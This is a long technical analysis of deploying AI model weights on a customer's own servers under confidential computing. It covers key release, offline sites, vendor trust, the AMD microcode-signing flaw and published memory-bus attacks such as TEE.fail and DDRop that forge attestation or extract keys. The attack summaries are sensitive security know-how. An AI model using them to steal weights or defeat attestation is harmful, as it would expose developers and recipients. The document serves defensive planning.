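The second option is to install the service on the recipient's premises. In NVIDIA's virtual-machine architecture, which takes this approach, the developer loads the model key and the policy into an on-premises key service. Restarts then need no connection to the developer, and the recipient can block that connection in its firewall. But the service is now on the premises of the party it is supposed to protect the key from. If the recipient's administrators can change the policy or read the service's storage, encryption no longer protects the weights from the recipient. NVIDIA's container documentation requires the verifier and key service to run in a "trusted environment". To protect the weights, this must be an environment that the developer trusts.

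Confidential AI's design runs the key service inside its own confidential virtual machine. If that virtual machine ran on the recipient's premises, the developer could check it remotely, give it the model key and let it check the others. This keeps ordinary administrators away from the key, but an attack that defeats the chip's protection would expose both the key service and the model. A hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for storing keys, avoids relying on the same kind of chip, provided only the developer can administer it.

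A third party makes the most sense when neither side will accept the other's control. Its contract can require both sides to approve any policy change. To limit the damage if the third party fails, the developer can split the model key, keep one part and give the third party the other, so that the virtual machine needs both parts. A restart would then fail if either the developer's or the third party's service were down.

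The hospital has a network connection and can tolerate a short outage, so it can reasonably accept a service that the developer runs, as long as the contract sets a maximum time for restoring the service and guarantees the hospital a say in new reference values.

### Sites without an outside connection

Some recipients, such as defence ministries, may allow no outside connection, but a verifier run on site still needs one. The software described in NVIDIA's *Attestation using Local Verifier* compares the measurements locally but uses NVIDIA's online services for reference values and revocation checks. Intel's option for checking GPUs locally has the same dependency.

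An isolated site therefore needs its own copies of this data. NVIDIA's command-line attestation tool lets an operator change the addresses it uses for the two services, so it could use a copy inside the site. NVIDIA's *Customer-Managed Attestation* describes a product called Trust Outpost that stores the data on the customer's premises and suits sites with no outside connection. Customers need an agreement with NVIDIA to get it.

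Outdated revocation data mainly endangers the developer. If NVIDIA revokes a GPU's certificate in March and the site last updated its revocation data in January, the GPU will still pass. Outdated reference values inconvenience the recipient, because a legitimate firmware update fails the check until the new values arrive. Reference values may also stop working on a fixed date. In Intel's sample reports, the certificates for the GPU reference values expire in October and December 2027, while the GPUs' own certificates run to the year 9999.

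The recipient decides what data enters an isolated site, so it could hold back a revocation. An online verifier can include a nonce (a value used only once) in its revocation query, and Intel's samples record whether the answer contained the right one. An isolated site relies on stored answers, which cannot contain a nonce chosen later, so the developer has to set a maximum age for the data and check it against a clock that the recipient cannot turn back. NVIDIA's reference-value service does not indicate how long a copy stays valid, according to the IETF wiki page *nvidia endorsement distribution api*. The developer and the recipient must therefore agree on a maximum age and bring in fresh data before the stored copy reaches it, for example on a disk each month.

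CENSUS also describes a form of encrypted storage that needs no key service after setup. The virtual machine creates the storage key itself and seals it with a virtual TPM, a software version of the security chip found in most PCs. Only the same virtual machine in a verified state can recover the key. In a sealed deployment, the developer would release the model key once, and the virtual machine would store the weights on a disk encrypted this way. Restarts would then work offline, but the developer could no longer cut off access by refusing a key, so this option makes sense only for a model that the developer is prepared never to withdraw. The virtual TPM would have to run inside the protected environment, because the recipient controls everything outside it.

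### The Weight Custody Manifest

Developers and recipients currently have to write their own release terms. In September 2026, the confidential-computing company OPAQUE released the Weight Custody Manifest, an open format for stating them. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE explains the format in the Agentic AI Foundation's *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*. A manifest is a file that identifies the weights and lists the approved software measurements and the hardware evidence that a machine must supply. The developer and the custodian, which runs the key service, both sign it. The key service is set to accept one particular manifest, so a machine cannot be used to substitute a looser policy.

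The joint signature could prevent the developer from approving a new image alone, but only if the custodian is independent of the developer, because a developer that also runs the key service supplies both signatures. The hospital would gain a say in approving images by acting as custodian or appointing one, but the developer would then have to let someone else run the key service.

The format also requires a machine that keeps running after its first check to renew its authorisation at set intervals. If it fails to renew, it must stop serving and erase the model key. This lets the developer switch off a running model by refusing renewal, so the recipient should negotiate the interval and the grounds for refusal. Siddique warns that a status change in the Python code does not prove that a production system has erased the key from memory.

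OPAQUE has published little evidence from real hardware. In Siddique's demonstration, the key service released a placeholder key for an approved measurement and withheld it for a changed one, but the attestation evidence was simulated in software both times. Pogorelec (2026), in *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, reports that the 91 public tests also use synthetic certificates and skip the cryptographic checks on GPU evidence. OPAQUE says it has run the exchange on an H100 and on cloud servers with AMD and Intel processors. The specification has not reached version 1.0, and for now it is more useful as a checklist for a contract than as a finished security product.

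### The cost in speed

Attestation delays startup but does not slow down individual queries. The slowdown while the model runs comes mainly from encrypting traffic between the CPU and the GPU and from the extra time it takes to start each piece of work on the GPU. NVIDIA's figure of up to 98% of unprotected speed is based on its own results. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek, Copik and colleagues, 2025), a paper from ETH Zurich with support from Intel, provides a comparison.

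| | NVIDIA | Chrapek and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | HGX B300 system | One H100 NVL with 94 GB |
| CPU | Intel, with TDX | AMD EPYC 9V84, in a machine rented from Azure |
| Model | Qwen3.5, 397 billion parameters | Llama2, 7 billion parameters |
| Inference software | SGLang | vLLM |
| Baseline | A virtual machine with protection off | An Azure virtual machine without protection |
| Loss of throughput | 1.0% to 7.5% | 4.4% to 7.5% |

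NVIDIA tested 14 combinations of prompt length and number of simultaneous requests, and the loss was 2% or less in only two. The average loss was 2.8% with prompts of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and 4.9% with prompts of about 1,000. NVIDIA also measured the time until the first token of an answer appears, which matters to a doctor waiting at a screen, but did not include it in its table of results.

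The two tests gave different results for busy servers. Chrapek and colleagues found that the loss shrank as the GPU handled more requests together. In NVIDIA's test with short prompts, the loss grew from 2.0% with four simultaneous requests to 7.5% with 128, then fell to 4.6% with 256. Neither test used the hospital's GPUs. The hospital could plan for a loss of about 8%, then measure its own workload before buying more hardware.

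Both baselines were already virtual machines, so a recipient that now runs models directly on its servers will lose some additional speed. When Chrapek and colleagues ran models on Intel CPUs alone, moving to an ordinary virtual machine reduced speed by 1.8% to 5.4%, before any protection was added. The loss can be far larger when a model is spread across several machines. Chrapek and colleagues cite earlier research in which virtual machines with one H100 each exchanged data at 3 GB per second with protection and 40 GB per second without it.

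A small model may not need a GPU. Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 7B with few simultaneous requests and found that, at cloud prices, a protected H100 cost up to twice as much per token as a protected Intel CPU. The difference disappeared at 128 simultaneous requests, or at fewer when prompts were longer. If the model ran only on a CPU, the developer would also not need to check a GPU or trust its vendor.

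## What both sides take on trust from the hardware vendor

The hospital's release policy checks the server against information from AMD and NVIDIA. Their certificates identify the chips, and their signatures determine which firmware the chips accept. For the GPU, NVIDIA also publishes the reference values and reports which certificates it has revoked. If either company abused this position or made a mistake, the server could still pass every check in the policy.

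### Six powers that attestation does not check

A vendor could do any of the following without an attestation report revealing it.

| Power | Why the check still passes | Whom it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Certify a false device | The certificate is genuine, although the key behind it belongs to ordinary software | The developer, whose model key goes to an unprotected machine |
| Sign altered firmware | The chip accepts the vendor's signature, and the vendor adds the new hash to its reference values | Both |
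| Publish wrong reference values | Firmware with a serious flaw matches the list | Both, if the flaw exposes memory; the recipient alone, if the list omits sound firmware and the machine fails |
| Withhold a revocation | The vendor's records still show a stolen key as valid | Mainly the developer |
| Run its verification service dishonestly | The service signs a pass for evidence that should fail | The developer; the recipient instead, if the service fails a sound machine |
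| Act under a government order | The order can require any of the above | Whichever party the government is targeting |

NVIDIA holds the first five powers over its own GPUs. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a 2026 conference paper by Gu, Valdez and colleagues from IBM Research and Ohio State University, traces a GPU check step by step. The verifier uses a stored copy of the root certificate instead of the one the driver supplies, so a tampered driver cannot get a false one accepted. The stored copy is still NVIDIA's certificate, so this step does not restrain NVIDIA.

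A false certificate endangers the recipient only if a contractor runs the machine and could then read the prompts. Altered firmware can harm either side. CPU firmware that exposed protected memory to the host would give the recipient's administrators the weights. Firmware that collected prompts would endanger the recipient, although it would still need a way to send them out.

Vendors have little commercial reason to do any of this, since one proven case could ruin the market for their protected chips. Honest mistakes and government orders are more likely, and both could leave the attestation report looking normal. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA are all American companies, so a single US order could cover both vendors whose chips are in the hospital's server and might forbid them to tell anyone.

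### What researchers could learn about NVIDIA's GPU protection

Outsiders can check only part of what NVIDIA has built. Gu and colleagues name three obstacles: NVIDIA publishes no detailed specifications, most of the software is closed-source, and the system is very complex because NVIDIA added the protection to older components. NVIDIA has released the source code of its kernel driver and attestation tools, but not that of the GPU's firmware or of CUDA, which programs use to run calculations on the GPU.

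The team worked around this by altering the open driver to record its exchanges with the GPU and by loading modified libraries alongside the closed software. They then compared the results with NVIDIA's patents and talks. Some basic facts remained uncertain, including which processor inside the GPU produces the attestation reports. NVIDIA named one in a talk and a different one in its patents. The team's preprint, *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025), left the matter open, and the 2026 version favours the patents. The researchers consider the difference harmless because both processors are inside the trusted area. However, an auditor who doesn't know which component signs the report can hardly examine how that component protects its key.

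One experiment tested the GPU's firewall, which is supposed to stop the host from reading the GPU's control registers. A program read the whole 16 MB register area of an H100 in about 4.2 million four-byte reads, first with protection off and then with it on. With protection on, 99.78% returned zero. This is encouraging, although a zero could mean either that the firewall blocked the read or that no register exists at that location. Another 1,042 locations still returned values. No public document explains what most registers do, so the researchers could not judge whether these values reveal anything important. They asked NVIDIA to explain them.

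They also examined six routes by which data travels between the virtual machine and the GPU. On the route for driver commands, they decoded 1,588 types of command and found that the system encrypts the contents but leaves most of the metadata readable in shared memory. A hostile host could follow the driver's activity and might alter the metadata to make the GPU repeat, skip or reorder commands. On another route, large transfers took measurably longer than small ones, so timing could reveal their size. The commands to erase GPU memory are signed, but the signal that reports completion has no protection against tampering.

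The researchers did not obtain readable weights or prompts through any of these findings. However, the weights travel through CUDA, and the paper lists the security of that route as unknown because the software is closed. The researchers describe what NVIDIA would need to encrypt there, but label the description as speculation. The developer therefore has only NVIDIA's assurance that the most valuable data in a sealed deployment is protected.

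The study covers a single H100 in each virtual machine, with driver versions 550 and 570. The hospital's GPUs belong to the later Blackwell generation and need version 580 or newer. Gu and colleagues found signs in the driver that Blackwell can start its security firmware in a different order. The hospital's server may lack the weaknesses they found or have new ones. The team reported its findings to NVIDIA, so a developer could ask NVIDIA which weaknesses it has fixed and in which driver version.

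Outside researchers have examined CPU protection more than GPU protection. The same paper cites eight studies of flaws in AMD's SEV-SNP and four in Intel's TDX, including Google's security reviews of both. It cites no comparable review of NVIDIA's GPU firmware. Researchers have had more opportunity to look for flaws in AMD's protection, so the longer list doesn't prove that it is worse.

### How an AMD mistake let others sign microcode

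In September 2024, Google researchers told AMD about a flaw (CVE-2024-56161) that let outsiders produce microcode its processors would accept. Microcode is the low-level code inside a processor that controls how it carries out instructions. AMD distributes patches for it, and the processor is supposed to reject any patch without a valid AMD signature.

Solar Designer (2025) quotes Google's explanation of the flaw in *AMD Microcode Signature Verification Vulnerability*, a post to a security mailing list. A processor checks both the public key that comes with a patch and the contents of the patch. For each, it computes a short value that should be practically impossible to reproduce from different input. AMD computed these values with CMAC, a function for authenticating messages between parties who share a secret key. Anyone who knows the key can find a different input that gives the same value.

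Every AMD processor of the affected design needed the same CMAC key, so extracting it from one chip would have been enough to attack them all. Google found that an old AMD Zen 1 processor used an example key that NIST, the US standards agency, had already published, and that AMD had kept using it until at least Zen 4. With this key, the researchers created their own public keys that passed as AMD's. They also created a microcode patch with the same signature as a message AMD had signed.

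The flaw let an attacker sign altered firmware, one of the vendor powers in the table, without AMD's cooperation or its private key. According to AMD's security bulletin, an attacker needs administrator rights on the machine and could then defeat the secrecy and integrity of a virtual machine under SEV-SNP. In a rented data centre, that attacker would be a rogue employee or an intruder, but in a sealed deployment the recipient's own administrators have these rights as part of their job.

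AMD repaired the flaw by replacing CMAC in the check with a secure hash function. It also updated the AMD Secure Processor, a separate small processor on the chip, so the new check is in place before the main cores can try to load a tampered patch. Otherwise, an attacker could have loaded malicious microcode before the repair took effect.

The fix took months to reach everyone. Google reported the flaw on 25 September 2024, and AMD gave its customers a confidential fix on 17 December. In January 2025, the computer maker ASUS mentioned the patch in public release notes. Tavis Ormandy, one of the Google researchers AMD credits with reporting the flaw, wrote that this was "the first time I've been allowed to see the patch". AMD and Google disclosed the flaw on 3 February, and Google published the technical details on 5 March. On 7 April, AMD added Zen 5, its newest processor generation, to the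 list of affected products.

Other suppliers in the chain could do little to speed this up or check it. Red Hat, which makes a widely used version of Linux, says in its notice *CVE-2024-56161* that it has very limited or no visibility into such files from hardware vendors, and that in most cases it only passes them on to customers.

Attestation could not protect against the flaw until AMD had a fix, because the developer had no repaired version to require. Afterwards it became the developer's main protection. The recipient installs the new firmware from the server's manufacturer and restarts the machine, and the attestation report then shows whether the fix is active. A developer relying on this has to set precise minimum versions. The illustrative policy for the hospital accepted CPU security firmware "1.55 or later", which is too loose. AMD's minimum is 1.55.29 for the EPYC 7003 series,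 1.55.40 for the 9004 series and 1.55.59 for the 9005 series. Each series also has its own minimum microcode version.

### Device keys that cannot change

AMD could correct its mistake with an update, but a vendor has far fewer options if the weakness lies in a key that is part of the chip. NVIDIA burns a unique identity key into each GPU during manufacture, and Gu and colleagues describe this key as immutable. The GPU also derives an attestation key from a built-in secret and measurements of its firmware, so changing that firmware can produce a new attestation key. But the identity key has to sign the new key's certificate, so the new key is only as trustworthy as the identity key.

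Chip makers have relied on elliptic-curve signatures for attestation, and a sufficiently large quantum computer could break those. If an attacker had this or another practical way to break the signature scheme behind the identity keys, they could calculate a GPU's private identity key from its public certificate, without touching the GPU, and use it to certify a fake device. If the vendor then left the certificates valid, developers could no longer tell real GPUs from fake ones. If it revoked them all, every recipient with those GPUs would lose its sealed models at the next restart.

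A vendor could avoid this choice by replacing each device's identity key before the old scheme fails. New firmware could create a second key under a stronger scheme and sign it with the old key. The vendor would then record the new key and stop accepting the old one. Once the old scheme had failed, the vendor could not distinguish a genuine request to register a new key from a forged one. An isolated site would have to take part too, perhaps by carrying its requests out on a disk.

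Even this would not help if the chip's permanent startup code could check firmware signatures only under the broken scheme, because an attacker could then sign firmware that the chip would accept. Certificate expiry won't force anyone to deal with the problem either, since GPU certificates effectively never expire, as Intel's samples show. Before buying a server it expects to keep for many years, a developer or recipient should ask each vendor whether it can replace the identity keys and whether the startup code supports a second signature scheme.

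### The dispute over H20 chips

The recipient also has reasons to doubt the vendor, and China's government raised them publicly in 2025. On 31 July, China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU designed for the Chinese market to comply with US export limits. Fortune (2025) reports that the regulator was concerned that NVIDIA's chips could be tracked and turned off remotely. The regulator demanded that NVIDIA explain "backdoor safety risks" and provide supporting documents. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to access or control a system.

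The regulator acted partly because it was worried about a US proposal to build tracking functions into exported chips, according to Reuters' *Nvidia denies backdoor risks in H20 AI chip amid China's cybersecurity concerns* (2025). The United States had lifted a ban on H20 sales only weeks earlier. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* gives the regulator's notice in English. The notice cites unnamed American AI experts as saying that NVIDIA's technology for tracking and remote shutdown was already mature, but it does not describe any test of an H20.

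NVIDIA denied having any backdoors. In a longer reply, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, it argued that hidden controls would give hackers a single point of failure to exploit. It cited the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government encryption device that gave the authorities a way to read users' messages, and in which researchers found fundamental flaws. NVIDIA also rejected a comparison with the remote-wipe feature on phones, because the owner chooses to use that feature and controls it.

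Nobody has publicly shown a backdoor in the H20, which is some evidence for NVIDIA's denial. But a recipient cannot verify the denial because the firmware is closed, which also prevented Gu and colleagues from finishing their analysis. The denial also describes the chips as they were in 2025, and NVIDIA can change their behaviour with a signed update. A recipient should assume that NVIDIA could add a backdoor but has a strong commercial reason not to.

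NVIDIA could disable a sealed model without a hidden switch, by revoking the GPU's certificate. The GPU could still run other software, including freely downloadable models, but the verifier would not release the sealed model's key the next time the virtual machine restarted. A US order to revoke the certificates of GPUs in one country would therefore shut down sealed models there within weeks or months, as machines restarted.

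A country can refuse the vendor altogether, but its companies may then run short of chips. Tom's Hardware reports that after President Trump allowed exports of the more powerful H200 in December 2025, Beijing did not let Chinese companies buy it and relied on domestic chip makers instead. One technology executive told the Financial Times that all the domestic suppliers had sold out.

### US rules on chip location

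The tracking that worried the Chinese regulator has since become partly real. *Tracking AI Chips*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that American policymakers want it because large-scale smuggling of AI chips undermines export controls. NVIDIA introduced Fleet Intelligence in 2025, initially for customers to monitor their own GPUs. Tom's Hardware reported early on that NVIDIA had demonstrated the location feature only in confidence and had not formally confirmed it.

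On 30 November 2026, NVIDIA announced that it will require the tool for "neocloud" providers (newer cloud companies that rent out GPUs) outside the United States. The tool lets them prove the identity and location of their chips in audits by the US Commerce Department, and it already covers more than 100,000 GPUs. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* explains that it uses data from the server and the delay in communications. A short delay limits how far away the chip can be.

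*Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that describes the announcement as a shift from NVIDIA's earlier opposition to tighter controls. The new rule does not contradict the denial of 2025, because reporting a chip's location is much less intrusive than shutting the chip down or reading its data. However, one of NVIDIA's arguments at that time relied on the difference between hidden controls and optional software that the customer controls. The rule weakens that argument because the software is no longer optional for the affected cloud companies.

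Congress may go further. Lawmakers are considering the Chip Security Act, which would require a way to verify where exported AI chips are, for the annual defence bill. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the measures "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that, according to Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the bill, NVIDIA's representatives responded in private with "yeah, of course we can do this", but put nothing in writing. His account supports the Chinese regulator's view that tracking was feasible, but not its suspicion that the H20 contained hidden tracking.

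The Chip Security Act would let the Commerce Department choose among several verification methods. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), a blog post by a self-described non-expert, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March. That version allows software, firmware or hardware mechanisms, as well as physical ones such as periodic on-site audits. The department would have up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the first requirements. Rehman objects that smugglers could move chips before an audit they know is coming.

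These rules would not affect a hospital in the United States. A recipient abroad should find out which mechanism applies to its server before it signs a contract for a sealed model. A chip that must answer location signals needs a network connection, which a defence ministry may forbid, so an audit would suit an isolated site better. If the mechanism uses firmware, the recipient has to accept one more piece of vendor code that it probably can't inspect. The developer might welcome the mechanism, since an ordinary attestation report does not show whether someone has moved the server to another country.

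### Ways to depend less on one vendor

Several measures can limit a vendor's powers, but each leaves some of them untouched.

| Measure | Power it limits | What the vendor could still do |
|---|---|---|
| Independent verifier | Running the verification service dishonestly; publishing wrong reference values, if the verifier keeps its own list | Sign altered firmware that reports an approved version |
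| Register of known chips | Certifying a false device | Copy the identity of a registered chip, if it has kept the key |
| Second root of trust from another vendor | Certifying a false device, signing altered firmware | Collude with the other vendor, or receive the same government order |
| Open design for the root of trust | Hiding functions or overlooking mistakes in that component | Keep the rest of the chip closed |
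| Public firmware log | Signing altered firmware for a single target | Publish flawed firmware openly |
| Outside inspection of chips and firmware | Hiding functions in the hardware or code | Supply different chips or code to other buyers |

The easiest first step is to set up an independent verifier. The developer can run one with its own software, as long as that software verifies GPUs itself, unlike Intel's service, which relies on NVIDIA for this. The verifier should also have its own lists of approved firmware and rejected chips. If researchers announce that they have extracted a chip's key, the developer can then block that chip without waiting for the vendor to revoke its certificate.

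The developer can also register the chips. Each GPU has a unique identity, so someone the developer trusts could record the identities of the hospital's eight GPUs and two processors at installation. The key service would release the model key only to those chips. A certificate for a made-up device would then be useless, and a request from a registered chip at an unexpected time would stand out in the log. The hospital would face some delay whenever it replaced a faulty part.

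A cautious developer may also wait before approving new firmware, to give others time to find problems. But a fixed waiting period would have been dangerous with the AMD flaw, because every day of delay would have left the old, forgeable check in use. It makes more sense to delay approval only for routine updates, and to approve security fixes as soon as the developer has tested them.

A second root of trust helps only if both vendors vouch for the same thing. In the hospital's server, AMD and NVIDIA each vouch only for their own chips. Gu and colleagues describe a closer example. Some NVIDIA systems include a security chip from Microchip, another American company, and both that chip and the GPU's own startup code check the GPU's first firmware. This guards against a fault in one of the checks, but if both accept NVIDIA's signature, both will also accept altered firmware that NVIDIA has signed.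 To guard against that, the second chip would have to record the firmware's hash and sign it with its own key, and the developer would have to compare that hash with its own list. A recipient that fears a US order would also need the second vendor to be outside the United States.

Two open projects address the secrecy around roots of trust. OpenTitan, led by the British non-profit lowRISC with support from Google, is a complete design for a separate security chip. Caliptra, which AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA started, is a design for a component inside a larger processor. Both publish their hardware designs and firmware, so anyone can study how the component handles keys and checks signatures. A reviewer with that kind of access might have recognised AMD's CMAC key as a published example. Caliptra can also require the machine's owner to sign its firmware as well, so that the vendor could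 not change that firmware on its own. In a sealed deployment, the parties would have to settle in the contract whether the developer or the recipient holds the owner's key. Neither project publishes the design of the rest of a GPU, including the CUDA route that Gu and colleagues could not assess, and the vendor still issues the device certificates.

In a public firmware log, the vendor records the hash of every version it signs. Nobody can secretly edit the log, and verifiers reject any version missing from it. A vendor under pressure to prepare special firmware for one ministry would then have to publish its hash, and researchers could ask what the unexplained version was for. The log needs independent witnesses to confirm that everyone sees the same entries. It also works only if the chip reports its firmware accurately, so it complements a second root of trust.

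Inspecting the chips is the most expensive measure. A laboratory can remove a chip's layers, photograph the circuits and compare them with the design, but this destroys the chip. Gu and colleagues note that even opening a modern GPU's package carries a high risk of permanent damage. An inspector can therefore examine only samples, which should come from ordinary stock so that the vendor cannot select them. A confidential review of the firmware's source code costs less and would answer more of the open questions about NVIDIA's GPUs, provided the laboratory can build the code and check that the result has the same hash as the firmware on sale. A single hospital is unlikely to persuade NVIDIA to allow such a review, but a large developer or a national security agency could make it a condition of purchase and share the result with smaller buyers.

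## What changes when the recipient holds the machine

Even if AMD and NVIDIA make no mistakes, the weights run on a server that the hospital owns. Hospital technicians can open the case, attach equipment and close it again. The hospital also runs the cameras and keeps the visitor log, so the developer has no independent record of who touched the machine.

TEE makers assume that a machine's host will not physically attack it. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) explains that AMD designed its technology to protect against a hostile hypervisor but made this same assumption about the host. A cloud company usually runs the hypervisor and hosts the hardware, so its customers rely on its physical security without having to trust its hypervisor. In a sealed deployment, the recipient does both, so the developer has no trusted host to keep the hardware physically secure.

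Cloud customers have some grounds for that trust. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post on an Ethereum research forum by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, describes the armed guards, biometric checks and constant surveillance at Google's data centres. A physical attack there would involve several people, any of whom might leave traces or report it. At the hospital, one administrator with a key to the server room may be able to carry out the attack alone.

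### Cheap attacks on server memory

In 2025, researchers published three attacks that defeat a TEE's memory encryption using a small device placed between the processor and the memory modules. A fourth, DDRop, followed in September 2026.

| Attack | Memory type | Protection affected | Reported equipment cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX | About $1,000 |
| Battering RAM (2025) | DDR4 | Intel SGX, AMD SEV-SNP | Under $50 |
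| TEE.fail (2025) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP, and NVIDIA's GPU attestation indirectly | Under $1,000 |
| DDRop (2026) | DDR5 | Intel SGX and TDX, AMD SEV-SNP | $159 in parts |

*TEE.fail* matters most for sealed models because it works on DDR5, the memory in current servers. Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at around $170,000. They built theirs from second-hand parts and describe the attack as within reach of hobbyists. They extracted attestation keys from Intel machines with "UpToDate" status, which Intel gives only to machines with current security updates. With such a key, they could sign attestation reports for software running outside a TEE.

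The team also presented another computer's NVIDIA attestation as its own and ran an unprotected language-model application that still passed NVIDIA's check. The CPU's report ties a GPU to its machine, so once the team could forge that report, the GPU's own report provided no further assurance.

The results for AMD were less severe. On AMD's newest processors, Chuang and colleagues extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine, but they did not report extracting the attestation key, which AMD keeps in a separate security processor. The developer of the hospital's model still has reason to worry, because the hospital's virtual machines also hold secrets in memory, including the private key that unlocks the model key.

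### How the vendors replied

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) confirms that the attack extends to its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon Scalable processors and to Xeon 6, and repeats that physical attacks of this type are out of scope. Intel had been blunter about WireTap, saying that its memory encryption offers "limited confidentiality protection, and no integrity or anti-replay protection" against physical attackers, according to eSecurity Planet's *WireTap Attack Exposes Intel SGX DDR4 Weakness*.

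AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations, for the same reason. The Hacker News (2025) reports that AMD had given the same answer about Battering RAM, as did Arm, which designs processors for other manufacturers.

NVIDIA learned of TEE.fail in June 2025 and acknowledged it. Cybersecurity Help's *TEE.Fail attack exposes secrets in Intel and AMD secure enclaves* reports that NVIDIA was preparing a public statement. NVIDIA's 2026 reference architecture leaves physical attacks out of scope, so a developer cannot expect more protection against them from NVIDIA than from the CPU makers.

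The vendors advertise broader protection than these exclusions allow. In its annual security report, Intel (2026) promises customers that they can "protect data and models throughout the AI lifecycle". This is fair for a company that rents servers in a guarded data centre. A developer that ships weights to customers' buildings should first read the exclusions and ask the vendor in writing whether they apply to its deployment.

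### What a leaked attestation key does to the checks

If the hospital had bought an Intel server and a technician had extracted its attestation key, the technician could write a report with the values the developer's release policy expects and sign it with that genuine key. The developer's service would then encrypt the model key for a machine the technician chose. A fresh nonce wouldn't prevent this, because the technician could sign a new report at any time.

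That machine could be an ordinary computer in another country. The technician can copy the encrypted weights from the hospital's disks, and the key service would log a normal release to an approved machine. Regular re-attestation would not expose the fraud either, because the technician could forge those reports too.

The release policy's one remaining defence is the check for revoked certificates, but it works only after the vendor learns about the leak, and the technician has no reason to disclose it. A valid report therefore gives good assurance against an attack by an outsider who has broken into the hospital's network, but much weaker assurance against one by the people who hold the machine.

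### Newer attacks in 2026

A recipient can use the DDRop attack to deceive the developer without extracting any key. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) made an Intel TDX machine issue a valid report containing a false measurement, so that a virtual machine with a back door would pass as the approved one. Because a genuine chip signs the report with its own key, the vendor has no stolen key to revoke. The forgery works even in the stronger of TDX's two integrity modes. The attack also interferes with AMD's protected virtual machines, but the team reported forged attestation only on Intel.

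DDRop is also harder to notice. Earlier DDR5 equipment was bulky and slowed the memory down, but this device runs at full speed. Someone needs a few minutes with the machine to install it, and after that the attack runs entirely in software. The designs are public, so an attacker does not have to repeat the research.

A recipient may not need to open the case, because it also controls the software that runs the protected virtual machine. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack in which a malicious hypervisor can read and change memory protected by SEV-SNP or forge valid attestation reports. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) covers both Mior and Skyfall, another attack that exposes data in these virtual machines.

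Requiring repaired firmware does not help if the attacker has already extracted a permanent secret. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracts the root secret behind the attestation keys of AMD's EPYC Milan processors. The secret is set when the chip is made, and updates do not replace it. A developer should therefore leave Milan processors off its list of accepted hardware.

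### The price of an attack and the value of the weights

A leading model costs many millions of dollars to train. Equipment costing $1,000 is 0.01% of a $10 million training cost, and even the old estimate of $170,000 is under 2%. The price of the equipment therefore does not protect a model that valuable. DDRop's $159 figure excludes labour and research, so an attack costs more than that, but most of the cost is now a skilled person's time.

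The remaining deterrents are the law and the recipient's reputation. They should work reasonably well on a hospital, which is not in the business of selling AI models and would lose its service and face a lawsuit if caught leaking one. They work less well on a technician who might sell a copy without the hospital's knowledge, and hardly at all on a foreign intelligence service. De Meulemeester and colleagues also list tampering during delivery and government-compelled access as threats, so the weights could be exposed even if the recipient does nothing wrong.

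The number of recipients matters as much as their honesty. Suppose, for illustration, that each recipient carries a 1% chance per year that somebody extracts the weights. With 50 independent recipients, the chance of at least one theft in a year is about 40%, and if they all have the same model, one theft is enough to expose it. The total risk grows with each added recipient whatever the individual rate, so a developer that is comfortable with its first customer has to reconsider the risk as it adds more.

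### Ways to limit the damage

The simplest measure is to register the server's chips and release the model key only to them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes building this list from certificates in which the organisation managing a machine vouches for its CPU's unique identifier. In tests on Intel processors, checking the certificate added about five milliseconds. The hardware vendor's certificate ties each attestation key to one chip, so an attestation key stolen from an unlisted machine can't be used to obtain the model key.

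Sakurai's design assumes that attackers cannot reach the listed machines, but the hospital can reach its own, and a key extracted from its registered CPU would pass the check. A list therefore restores protection against thieves with other machines but not against the recipient. The developer should sign the certificates itself, since a recipient that signed them could add any machine to the list.

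Intel has a similar scheme, Platform Ownership Endorsements, in which the owner vouches for a machine. Resetting the machine to its factory state gives it a new identifier and invalidates the old endorsement, which offers a way to recover after a suspected leak. AMD's nearest equivalent is a signing key for registered cloud companies, so a hospital could not expect to use it.

The developer could put the server in a tamper-evident enclosure to guard against the hospital's own staff. A seal shows that someone has opened the case, and a more elaborate enclosure erases the keys when its sensors detect an intrusion. The sensors need their own power supply because the hospital can unplug the server. Someone the developer trusts must check the seal regularly. The enclosure would also burden the hospital, which could no longer replace a faulty memory module without calling in that person.

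In November 2026, AMD announced that it will offer tamper-resistant versions of its Versal chips (TechPowerUp, *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*). Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection for the back of the chip into the silicon. The announcement shows that AMD sees a market for physical protection. But Versal is a line for embedded and edge devices, separate from the EPYC processors in AI servers, so the new chips don't protect the hospital's server.

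Third-party custody goes further, because it restores the separation that TEE makers assumed. A data-centre company with no interest in the weights would keep the server in a locked cage and admit visitors only with the developer's approval. But the hospital would give up possession of the server, which was much of the reason for choosing a sealed model. Its records must stay on its premises, so it could at most let an outside company control a locked room in its building.

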